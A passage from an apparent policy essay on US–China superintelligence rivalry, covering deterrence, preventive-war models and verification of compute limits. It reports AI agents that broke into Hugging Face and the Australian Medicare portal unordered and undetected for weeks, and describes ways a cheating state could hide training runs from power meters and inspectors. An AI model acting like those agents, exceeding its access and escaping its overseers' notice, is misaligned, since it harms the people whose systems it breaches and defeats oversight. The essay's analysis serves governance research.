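Critics complain that *Superintelligence Strategy* mixes a prediction that states will behave this way with advice that they should. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney separates the two and breaks the prediction into three steps. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. He puts the chance that China would then attack American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States would back down after such an attack to avoid a world war also at 60%. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

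These are one specialist's judgments, and Delaney notes that the steps affect one another. For example, China would be less likely to attack if it expected the Americans to fight back. The calculation also shows that a prediction can be unlikely to come true even when each of its steps is more likely than not.

So far, the United States doesn't seem to be holding back. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a November 2025 executive order described a race for global technological dominance and compared the task to the Manhattan Project. That is close to the kind of announcement Hendrycks and colleagues said would invite sabotage.

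This counts against the claim that MAIM is already the default, but it doesn't refute the prediction. Mazarr says that most reports on Chinese official thinking find no sense that a strategic defeat is approaching. If Chinese leaders don't yet believe that superintelligence would give the United States complete dominance, they have no reason to threaten American projects. They might change their minds quickly, and the critics' objections would then matter a great deal.

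### Deterrence compared with racing

MAIM could be unreliable and still be better than an unrestrained race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) compares the choices in a payoff table. Supporters of racing see the payoffs roughly as follows, where each number shows how good the outcome is for one's own country.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
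| Race | 4 | 2 |

With these payoffs, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 instead of the 3 they would get if both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the winner might not dominate its rivals, because they could steal its models or sabotage its data centres, and that a rushed project is more likely to end in loss of control. They therefore reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. A country whose rival holds back now gains nothing by racing. They stress that only the order of the payoffs matters.

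A threat of sabotage could improve the situation further. If it reduced the payoff for racing alone to 2, two countries that were both holding back would each have a reason to continue. But a country that expected its rival to race would still race, since it would get 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. To change that, sabotage would also have to protect the country that held back, raising its payoff from 0 to more than 1. Holding back would then be better whatever the rival did. So the case for deterrence depends heavily on how well sabotage works, and the evidence is weakest on that question.

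Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves consideration, especially if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seemed imminent. But they expect it to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers advance without huge data centres, and sabotaging a few sites won't stop that progress. Deterrence would also require every important decision-maker to believe in both the danger and the threat, and in any crisis at least one of them may not.

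The effect of deterrence on the risk of losing control of AI is also uncertain. Slower development would give researchers more time to work on alignment, but a long standoff could also encourage governments to build AI systems to police and overpower rivals, which might make those systems more likely to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or racing carries the greater risk of nuclear war, and they prefer international cooperation to both.

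### Should data centres stay exposed?

Hendrycks and colleagues don't want states to harden their AI projects, and the action threshold helps explain why. Suppose, with invented figures, that the other side would still lose 100 if a bid succeeded, and that it can choose among three kinds of attack.

| Attack | Chance of success | Cost of attacking | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 0.2 | 2 | 10% |
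| Open cyberattack | 0.5 | 20 | 40% |
| Physical strike | 0.8 | 60 | 75% |

A government that was 80% sure of a rival's bid would choose a cyberattack, which has the largest net benefit (20, compared with 14 for covert sabotage and 4 for a physical strike). If the rival's defences made cyberattacks and covert sabotage useless, the government would launch a physical strike with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear this outcome because AI systems may become good enough at repairing software flaws to block most cyberattacks.

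The same defences would also prevent many attacks. A government that was 50% sure would covertly sabotage an exposed project but leave a hardened one alone. Hardening therefore makes attacks rarer but more violent. The most dangerous time may be while the defences are being built, because a rival could strike before they are complete.

Mazarr would accept that risk. In his view, the superpowers avoided war during the Cold War because neither could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM would leave both sides' AI projects permanently vulnerable to one. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to disperse and protect their own in case the promise is broken. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient and preparing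 defences against new AI-enabled weapons. Mueller, like Mazarr, was one of the original RAND critics.

Their advice makes most sense if superintelligence arrives gradually. Mazarr expects many small advances, with AI improving faster in some fields than in others, so that no country gains control over the rest all at once. A rival can tolerate a well-defended project if it expects to have time to respond to whatever the project produces. If recursive self-improvement could produce a decisive advantage within months, the same defences would look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja say that other states could treat the defences as confirmation of hostile intent.

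The no-hardening rule also conflicts with the effort to reach SL5. Delaney lists abandoning that goal among the policies that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race might support. But a lab that stopped at SL3 would leave its weights exposed to foreign spies as well as saboteurs. And if AI agents let small groups attack as capably as intelligence services, those groups could also breach a lab that had left itself open to Beijing.

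## Keeping an AI dispute from escalating to war

Disabling a rival's AI project before it succeeds is a preventive attack, one made now because the attacker expects the rival to be stronger later. War harms both sides so much that two governments should usually be able to find a deal that each prefers to fighting. In 1995 James Fearon explained why they sometimes fail. One reason is that states hide their strengths and weaknesses, so both sides can expect to win. Another is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can offer generous terms today, but nothing stops it from breaking them once it is more powerful. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that a large shift in power can cause war in this way even when neither side has misjudged the other.

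### When a declining state fights

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1, and one of them expects to fall far behind in AI. The figures are invented. If the declining state fights now, it has an even chance of winning everything permanently, which is worth 0.5. Subtracting 0.1 for the war's damage makes fighting worth 0.4.

If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can offer is everything today. The rival can't credibly promise anything for later, because by then it will be strong enough to take it all back. Let d be the weight the declining state puts on the future, from 0 if only today matters to 1 if only the future does. Peace is then worth 1 − d, and the state fights when

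0.4 > 1 − d, or d > 0.6

The weight d reflects both patience and how long the rival would take to pull ahead. If the rival needs 20 years, "today" lasts 20 years and the concessions are worth a lot. If it needs six months, nearly everything that matters comes afterwards, so d is close to 1. Slower AI progress would therefore reduce the pressure for war even if the rival ended up just as strong.

Nuclear weapons, by contrast, make an attack less likely. If the risk of nuclear retaliation raises the cost of war to 0.45, fighting is worth only 0.05, and the declining state attacks only when d exceeds 0.95. That would deter most governments, but perhaps not one that expected to lose everything within months.

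The model assumes that war would stop the rival's rise, but bombing data centres might only delay it. If the war had an even chance of stopping it, the war's lasting value would fall to 0.25 and the original threshold would rise from 0.6 to 0.85.

It also assumes that the shift in power is certain. Suppose instead that the declining state believes it will lose everything in the future with probability q and otherwise keep half. With d at 0.9, peace is worth 0.1 + 0.45 × (1 − q), and the state fights only if q is above one-third. Doubt about what AI can do may therefore keep the state from starting a war it would start if it were sure of losing everything.

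The model also leaves out the possibility that the rising state could slow down, share its technology or strike first. It ignores how allies, elections and anger affect leaders' decisions. It doesn't consider that superintelligence might escape everyone's control, in which case neither side would gain the advantage it sought. And it simplifies the harm from nuclear war to a single number, though nobody knows how such a war would end.

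### Who would attack whom

RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash set out the conditions that make a preventive attack tempting. Their working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether a state might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or to deny them to a rival. In the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they compare three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low. But they consider an attack more likely from a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly.

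The commitment problem helps explain why. A state with the only AGI is also in decline if it expects its rival to catch up, and it may have new weapons to use in the meantime. Suppose it holds everything today and expects to hold half later. Peace is then worth 1 − 0.5d. If AGI gives it a 90% chance of winning, a war with a cost of 0.1 is worth 0.8, so it fights when d exceeds 0.4. This threshold is lower than the 0.6 in the first example, even though the state with AGI expects to lose less. If AGI gives it only a 60% chance of winning, it never fights. The danger therefore depends on whether AGI makes attack much easier, which Fearon doubts where the target has nuclear weapons.

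Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that experts disagree widely about how likely preventive war is, with Hendrycks and colleagues near the top of the range and Burdette near the bottom. Leaders' beliefs matter as much as the technology. The newsletter Import AI points out an implication of the RAND work, which is that explaining powerful AI to political leaders could make an attack more likely, because a leader who has never heard of a decisive advantage won't go to war over one. But keeping leaders ignorant would be a poor policy, and they would probably find out at a worse time. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty can either strengthen the pressure to act or discourage leaders from taking a great risk against a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

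In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman apply the same logic to the leading state. The usual reason for racing to superintelligence, that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, also gives a rival who believes it a powerful reason to attack before the race ends. They conclude that the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it self-defeating, and that states would do better to agree not to build superintelligence.

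The trap exists only if the rival also believes that AI will bring a decisive advantage. If American leaders expected such an advantage while Chinese leaders expected a useful new industrial technology, the United States could race for some time without provoking an attack. Some evidence suggests that this is roughly the present situation. Relying on it would be unwise, because Chinese leaders can read what Americans say about winning and may come to share their belief.

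### The argument over bombing Chinese data centres

CNAS published Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026. The following week, the South China Morning Post reported that Stokes wanted the United States to prepare for extreme measures against Chinese AGI, including military strikes on data centres.

Other outlets put it more strongly. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, described the idea as "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens", and TechRadar's headline began "Bomb Chinese data centers". An AI-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), later presented the idea as a proposal.

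The summary on CNAS's website doesn't mention strikes, so someone who read only the summary could conclude that the press had made them up. CNAS recommends holding an exercise in which officials would work out when and how to intervene against a Chinese AGI project, preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first, and opening diplomatic channels on AI with China.

Wilkins and TechRadar both quote Stokes's list of ways to stop a leading state, and TechRadar includes the last option, bombing. According to the South China Morning Post, Stokes told an online event that agencies including the Defense Department should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. So he wants the government to prepare for the decision, but he doesn't advise it to strike.

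The label "former Obama official" is accurate but vague. Jacob Stokes served on the national-security staff of then-Vice President Joe Biden, according to USCC's *Jacob Stokes Bio* (2024). He holds no government post now, and nothing in the coverage suggests that the administration has adopted his ideas.

China's state press still treated it as official thinking. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* stressed that one of the think tank's founders, Kurt Campbell, later worked in the White House. It wrote of a "preemptive strike", where the South China Morning Post had written of preventive ones. Many lawyers accept preemptive strikes as lawful, but very few accept preventive ones. Global Times also quoted Stokes's remark about working "backwards from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that he had wanted to influence policy all along. But in the fuller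 quotation, he was describing how an earlier generation of policymakers had learned about nuclear weapons.

The newspaper's complaint is still reasonable, because a published discussion of strikes makes them easier to imagine, and Chinese planners have to allow for the possibility that Washington will take the advice. William Hartung, an American arms analyst, told the South China Morning Post that hitting data centres over how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness". The case for the exercise is that a president who first considers the question during a crisis will probably answer it badly. It would be safer to hold the exercise privately and include the option of doing nothing.

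### Data centres in other people's countries

The Intercept (2026) reports that Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. It describes this as the first deliberate military attack on private data centres. The strikes damaged buildings, started fires and cut power to equipment that served customers across the Middle East.

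American companies are nevertheless building more data centers in the region because it offers reliable energy, friendly regulation and nearby users. Asia Society lists commitments of $15.2 billion by Microsoft in the Emirates and more than $5.3 billion by Amazon in Saudi Arabia, and a large OpenAI project in Abu Dhabi. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such sites may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

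A data centre abroad also blurs the thresholds that keep a conflict limited. Suppose China wanted to slow an American project. Its leaders might see an attack on a site in the Gulf as much milder than one in Texas, while Washington might see the loss of its best model as equally serious in either place. The host country would also have been attacked, and might want to retaliate or to stay out of the conflict. Chinese companies train models abroad too, so an American strike could hit a neutral country.

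Governments can deal with some of these problems before construction starts by keeping the most important models at home, agreeing with the host country on who defends the site, and telling rivals how they would treat an attack on it.

### How an accident could look like an attack

A war could also begin without anyone deciding it was worth fighting. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal in 2026 were not acting on any government's orders. A similar agent from an American lab could get into a Chinese electricity company's network during a crisis over Taiwan. The company would then find a skilled intruder, working from American servers, inside equipment that could black out a city, which is much what it would find if the United States were preparing for war.

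Washington would deny responsibility, but it would also do so if it had ordered the intrusion. It might not know which lab to ask. OpenAI took about 54 days to discover the Medicare breach, and a government in a crisis may have only hours. Blaming a private company might not help either, because Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts consistently treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

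Yang Song and Zhang Huyue (2026) write in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that repeated incidents might teach both countries to hold back. But they add that the ambiguity might also provoke retaliation, or let a government attack on purpose and call it an accident.

Time pressure makes retaliation more likely even if the evidence stays the same. Let p be the chance that an intrusion is deliberate, W the loss from waiting a day if it is, and A the loss from hitting back if it isn't. A government that wants to minimise its expected loss retaliates at once when

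p × W > (1 − p) × A

Suppose a state puts the harm of wrongly waiting (W) at 40 and the harm of wrongly retaliating (A) at 60. With these invented figures, it retaliates if it is more than 60% sure that retaliation is justified. If its generals fear that the intruder will cut their communications within the hour, W might rise to 240, and the state would then retaliate if it were more than 20% sure.

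Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to shorten decision times by speeding up the automation of warfare. They worry that some states will let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have given assurances that they won't. But the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as the dead hand, to retaliate if its leaders were killed, and a weaker state that is losing ground might want something similar. Hidden cyberattacks add to the danger because a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had disabled some of its weapons, and both sides would then expect to win.

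AI might also help to keep the peace. Rendall and colleagues accept that it could give leaders better information and be less affected by the emotions that distort human judgment. But it can also inherit biases from human data, and an enemy can deceive it. They cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI built to expect rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

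No agent incident is known to have caused a confrontation between states. Australia responded to the Medicare breach with an investigation and plans for new laws. But Australia is an American ally and wasn't in a crisis at the time, so its restraint is weak evidence of what China would do.

### Hotlines and declared thresholds

A hotline gives officials on each side someone to call who can find out what is happening. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. The United States and China are at an earlier stage with AI. CNAS notes that Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Diplomats can use such a channel to plan meetings, but handling an emergency requires people on duty day and night with the authority to demand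 answers from labs.

In the example of the electricity company, American officials could find the lab, send its logs to Beijing, and announce the minute at which the lab would switch the agent off, rather than deny everything. If the intrusion stopped at that minute, Chinese officials would know that the Americans had found the right agent. They still wouldn't know whether someone had ordered the attack, but they would have more time to investigate. This only works if the lab has noticed that its agent is missing, so the usefulness of a hotline depends on how well labs monitor their agents.

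The cyber agreement that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached in 2015 is a partial precedent. Each government promised not to steal intellectual property by hacking for commercial gain, and they set up ways to exchange information and help with investigations. Yang and Zhang report that attacks traced to Chinese groups then fell sharply, but that the decline had begun before the agreement and may partly reflect a reorganisation of China's military and cyber agencies. The agreement is therefore modest evidence that such promises work, but it shows that the two governments can make them.

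Yang and Zhang want similar restraint over AI-assisted attacks on banks, communications and power grids. They argue that even the country with the best AI would remain vulnerable, because cyberattack is easier than defence. Governments could support this restraint by declaring that an attack on particular systems would bring a serious response. Such thresholds are easier to agree on than the disputed red lines for AI research, because both sides can tell what counts as a power grid.

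Declaring a threshold lets a rival know what it can get away with, and it can push a government to retaliate over an accident for fear of looking weak. To reduce the second problem, the threshold could be a failure to stop an intrusion within, say, 12 hours of a warning. The victim wouldn't have to guess at intentions, and a government that called its attacks accidents would still have to end them. A 12-hour deadline is useless against an attack that does its damage in minutes, which is a good reason to keep the most dangerous systems off any network that an agent can reach.

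### Promising not to use a lead

Hotlines and thresholds help with accidents, but not when a state correctly expects to lose everything. Patell and Guest address that problem by asking how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't threaten their survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. They call such a threat "trampling". They doubt that a decisive advantage is technically likely, but a rival might attack because it believes otherwise.

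A government can try to show that it doesn't want to trample anyone, or it can change its own options so that trampling becomes costly or impossible. For the first, it can use costly signals, which are actions that an aggressive government would be less willing to take. There are four kinds:

- Tying hands: the government pays only if it breaks its promise, for example through damage to its reputation.
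- Sunk costs: it pays in advance, whatever happens later.
- Instalment costs: it commits itself to paying over time.
- Reducible costs: it pays in advance but can recover some of the money by behaving as it promised.

Patell and Guest call the stronger measures foreclosure guarantees. These would make trampling extremely difficult or impossible.

They acknowledge two weaknesses. The first is that penalties that look large today may be trivial compared with the gains from dominance. If breaking a promise would do 10 units of harm to a government's reputation and bring it 100 units of benefit, an aggressive government would make the promise and break it later. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and other countries can punish a cheat only if they still have the power. The second is that a sincere president may have an aggressive successor, or might be changed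 by having overwhelming power.

Patell and Guest concede that their measures would probably fail if rivals were certain of American dominance and American hostility. But rivals may doubt at least three things: that AI can give a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it against them. In the earlier model, a state with d at 0.9 attacked if it saw more than a one-third chance of losing everything. If its leaders thought each of the three was 80% likely, multiplying them would give 51%, and the state would attack. If reassurance cut only the last figure to 50%, the product would be 32%, just low enough for the state to wait. The reassurance need not last forever, because the rival may expect to catch up.

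The practical options include rules on who may use the most powerful systems inside government, and changes to the law on war powers. Companies could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specs, the documents that set out how they want their models to behave. A company can rewrite a spec quickly, so foreign governments would probably give it little weight by itself. Limits built into hardware would be harder to reverse, but a rival would need some way to check them. Patell and Guest also mention more speculative devices, such as escrow arrangements and systems that degrade automatically.

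Patell and Guest argue that the United States would benefit most from all this, although some Americans will see it as a gift to China. Even a war the United States won would be extremely costly, they argue, and they point out that at times during the Cold War it put stability ahead of the ability to win a nuclear war when designing its nuclear forces. Their argument is persuasive as far as it goes, but acting on it would take discipline that Washington isn't showing, and official speeches about winning the AI race make quiet reassurance harder to believe.

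### Riding it out

RAND's AGI Rideout strategy assumes that reassurance may fail. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be able to survive the transition to AGI however it goes, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. They propose making the US AI industry harder to cripple and quickly developing countermeasures to new AI-enabled weapons. They were inspired by the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

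The strategy gives both governments less reason to attack. A Chinese government has less to gain from striking an industry that will recover, and an American government that can tolerate a Chinese lead has less reason to bomb Chinese data centres. Rideout is therefore also an alternative to the options Stokes listed.

Like other plans for hardening the AI industry, Rideout could alarm Beijing and depends on a gradual transition. If a rival gained several new weapons in a few months, countermeasures would come too late and resilience might only postpone defeat.

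The risk of alarming Beijing is a reason to combine resilience with reassurance, as Mazarr does in his proposal for mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In the earlier example of the declining state with d at 0.9, fighting was worth 0.4 and peace 0.1. If resilience lowers the value of fighting to 0.2, the state still attacks, because peace is worth only 0.1. If reassurance instead convinces the state that it will keep a fifth of everything later, the value of peace rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.28, but the state still attacks because fighting is worth 0.4. With both measures in place, peace is worth 0.28 and fighting 0.2, so the state does not attack.

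## Verifying agreed limits on AI development

A promise of restraint is more reassuring if a rival can check it. Verification means checking, by agreed or independent means, that a party keeps a commitment. States can reassure each other a little without verification, and MAIM would need some transparency to work well, but a treaty limiting AI would depend almost entirely on verification.

### What a verifiable commitment needs

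Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, works through a deliberately demanding case. The United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation, and to let the other side monitor it. Both can keep developing AI, but neither can take the other by surprise. Such a commitment needs five things:

- Something observable: a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, whereas a promise not to seek dominance gives inspectors nothing to measure.
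- A threshold: the two countries have to agree how much computation triggers the duty to declare. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals, four of which name a limit. The strictest would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, and the two loosest would allow a thousand times as many.
- Access: labs and cloud companies would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly run technical body would compare these with chip inventories and ask for a closer look when they didn't match.
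- An agreed meaning of breach: the countries would have to decide, for instance, whether a declaration that arrives a week late counts, and how to add up a run that a lab has split among several sites.
- Early detection: if inspectors discover a run after the lab has trained and copied the model, it is too late for a warning.

Daley assumes that both countries would rather have a warning than the chance to surprise the other. A country that expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly would have little reason to sign an agreement.

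### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

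Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 ambiguous sites, that one hides a violation, and that an inspector who visits it will always recognise it. Three inspections at random find it 15% of the time, and seven find it 35% of the time. If three of the 20 sites hide violations, the chance that three inspections find at least one is

1 − (17/20 × 16/19 × 15/18) ≈ 40%

With seven inspections, the chance of detection is about 75%. A few inspections are therefore much more likely to expose a large secret programme than to expose a single hidden test.

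Whether a 15% chance of discovery is enough to deter a violation depends on the penalty. If getting away with the violation is worth 10 units to the violator, the penalty must be above about 57 units. With a 35% chance of discovery, a penalty above about 19 is enough.

Inspectors can also use intelligence to choose which sites to visit. Suppose spies pick out five of the 20 sites, and there is an 80% chance that the single violation is at one of them. The inspectors visit those five first and use any remaining visits on the others.

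| How inspectors choose | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 15% | 35% |
| From a good tip (80% chance the violation is among the five) | 48% | 83% |
| From a list the cheat has learned to avoid (10% chance) | 6% | 22% |

In this example, three well-targeted inspections are better than seven random ones. But if the cheater knows what attracts suspicion, relying on the list is worse than choosing at random, so inspectors should keep some visits random.

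### Finding chips that nobody has declared

Negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test-ban treaty could rely on seismic signals from an earthquake or explosion to locate a site for inspection. An undeclared data centre produces no such signal, so inspectors looking for one would start by tracing chips.

Because so few companies make advanced chips, Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new chip from the factory to its data centre. Chips already sold are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only about 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which roughly limits how large a hidden cluster could be.

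Satellites can reliably find a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because its cooling towers look out of place on a fairly small building. In one test, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. If a state is hiding its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them can't be ruled out.

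How much this matters depends on the threshold. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach three of the proposed limits, assuming for illustration that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Hidden chips | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
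| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

Under the loosest limit, inspectors need to look only for very large sites, which are the easiest to find. Under the strictest limit, a site that looks like a supermarket could break the agreement within a month.

Because algorithms keep improving, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same dangers. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities without another training run by doing more computation when people use it. Some researchers would therefore limit AI research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits, including ways to find secret projects, but a few researchers with a new idea are much harder to detect than a data centre.

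### Checking a declared data centre

Once inspectors know about a site, they have to establish what its chips are doing. An electricity meter sits outside the chips and the operator's software can't falsify it, but its readings can't rule out undeclared work. The energy a chip uses for each operation depends on the data and the number format, both of which the operator controls. An operator can run the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for something else.

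Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested whether metering power could reveal hidden work on Nvidia A100 chips. Their cheating runs used the same energy as honest ones while hiding extra work equal to up to 41% of the machine's capacity. They calculate that in the worst case, a meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of capacity, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. Further checks and assumptions reduce that figure to about 6%, but inspectors don't yet have a practical way to make some of those checks.

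Inspectors could also keep a record of the data that enters and leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a device on every outside cable to compute a hash of the traffic, the kind of one-way scramble that protects passwords. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some hashes, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspector.

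If an operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record. If it misreported one in a million, the same checks would catch one only about 0.3% of the time. The device also can't stop a hidden job from running inside the building, but it makes the results hard to get out if someone watches for extra cables and for people carrying out disks. Cankaya and colleagues haven't built the device, but think a small team of engineers could produce a demonstration version in a few months.

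Chips could instead sign a record of their own activity that outsiders can check, a method called hardware attestation. It would need far fewer inspectors, but according to Kimpson and colleagues, the tamper-resistant components it requires don't exist yet. Each country would also suspect the other of having altered the chips. A capable state could hide a flaw in a chip during manufacture that nobody could reliably find and no software update could remove. Cankaya and colleagues therefore designed their device so that the two sides never have to trust the same processor.

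Physical inspection is the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as usable now, though it takes a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes live video tours, in which an auditor directs the camera, as relatively established and somewhat less invasive.

These methods work best together. A cheat who hides a training run within normal electricity use still has to get the finished model past the device on the cables, and inspectors can count the chips and look for a cable that bypasses the device. But all of these methods can fail if the real work happens at an undeclared site.

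### Why inspections expose secrets

States rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though arms races are expensive and inspections cost little by comparison. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to what inspectors can see. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

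In Iraq after the Gulf War, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were big enough to hide weapons work. But Saddam lived in them, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. He obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that there would have been no war in 2003 without this conflict between transparency and security, though that is hard to be sure of because the United States wanted to remove him anyway.

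Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count because they take years to build in the open. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because checking those limits would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen.

The 1980s treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles shows how negotiators can reduce the risk that inspections will expose secrets. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type but revealed no technical details of the others. Both sides accepted that the Soviet Union could hide some violations under this arrangement.

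Like a battleship, an AI data centre is large and slow to build. But the same chips may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn where a country's computing is weakest and how a leading lab organises its work.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that improved technology might not help verification, because tools that detect more violations can also detect more secrets. Daley thinks AI makes this problem worse. An analyst with a powerful model could combine harmless-looking compliance reports with satellite images and job advertisements to work out when a lab will finish its next system. The inspected state also has to consider what future models might find in data it hands over today.

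Suppose, with invented figures, that an agreement is worth 30 to the inspected state, and that its rival will sign only with at least a 60% chance of detecting a violation.

| Access | Detection now | Cost of exposed secrets now | Detection with better AI | Cost with better AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 40% | 10 | 55% | 20 |
| Records and site visits | 70% | 25 | 85% | 45 |
| Unrestricted | 95% | 60 | 99% | 90 |

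Today both states can accept an agreement verified through records and site visits. With better AI, every kind of access detects more cheating, but the states can no longer agree, because records alone still detect too little and visits harm the inspected state more than the agreement benefits it.

The opposite could easily happen. If better AI raised the detection rate using records alone to 65%, the two states could do without visits and both would be better off. Daley is right that a better monitor can make agreement harder, but engineers can influence how large that risk is.

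He also expects domestic politics to make things worse. During the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it was, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. If a state restricts access to protect its secrets, opponents of the agreement can cite the remaining doubt and demand stricter inspections, which makes the state more worried about exposing them.

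### Proving compliance without showing the work

Daley's answer is "filterability", which means that monitoring should separate the fact that a state is complying from all other information, and let that state check what the inspectors have learned. The purest version is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. With such a proof, a lab could in principle show that it had trained a model exactly as declared without revealing the data or the weights to anyone.

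The difficulty is that the proofs take so long to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that it takes two to four minutes to prove a single step of fine-tuning, or further training, on a model with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving every step of a 100-day training run on the same machines would take about 270 years.

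Checking a random sample of steps would take less computing than checking them all. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and the lab has falsified 5% of them. Proofs of 100 random steps would give an inspector a 99.4% chance of catching at least one falsified step, and would roughly double the computing needed for the run. The lab would have to lock in its records of every step before learning which ones the inspector had chosen. Nobody has shown that this works for the largest models, and frontier training may be harder to prove than the fine-tuning that Xia and colleagues describe.

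*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove how a finished model scores on a test, without proving anything about the training run. The developer first commits to a set of weights, which it can't later swap for others. An auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how that model scored. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. This could suit an agreement that restricted what models can do. Inspectors wouldn't learn how much computation the lab had used, which they need to know in Daley's case, and the lab might have a second model that it hadn't mentioned.

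In 2026, the methods that inspectors can rely on are mostly intrusive. The discreet methods are either designs or prototypes, or they are too expensive. A first agreement would probably have to resemble the missile treaty, with human inspectors under tight restrictions, and replace some of their visits with discreet methods as those improved.

### Do the sceptics have a case?

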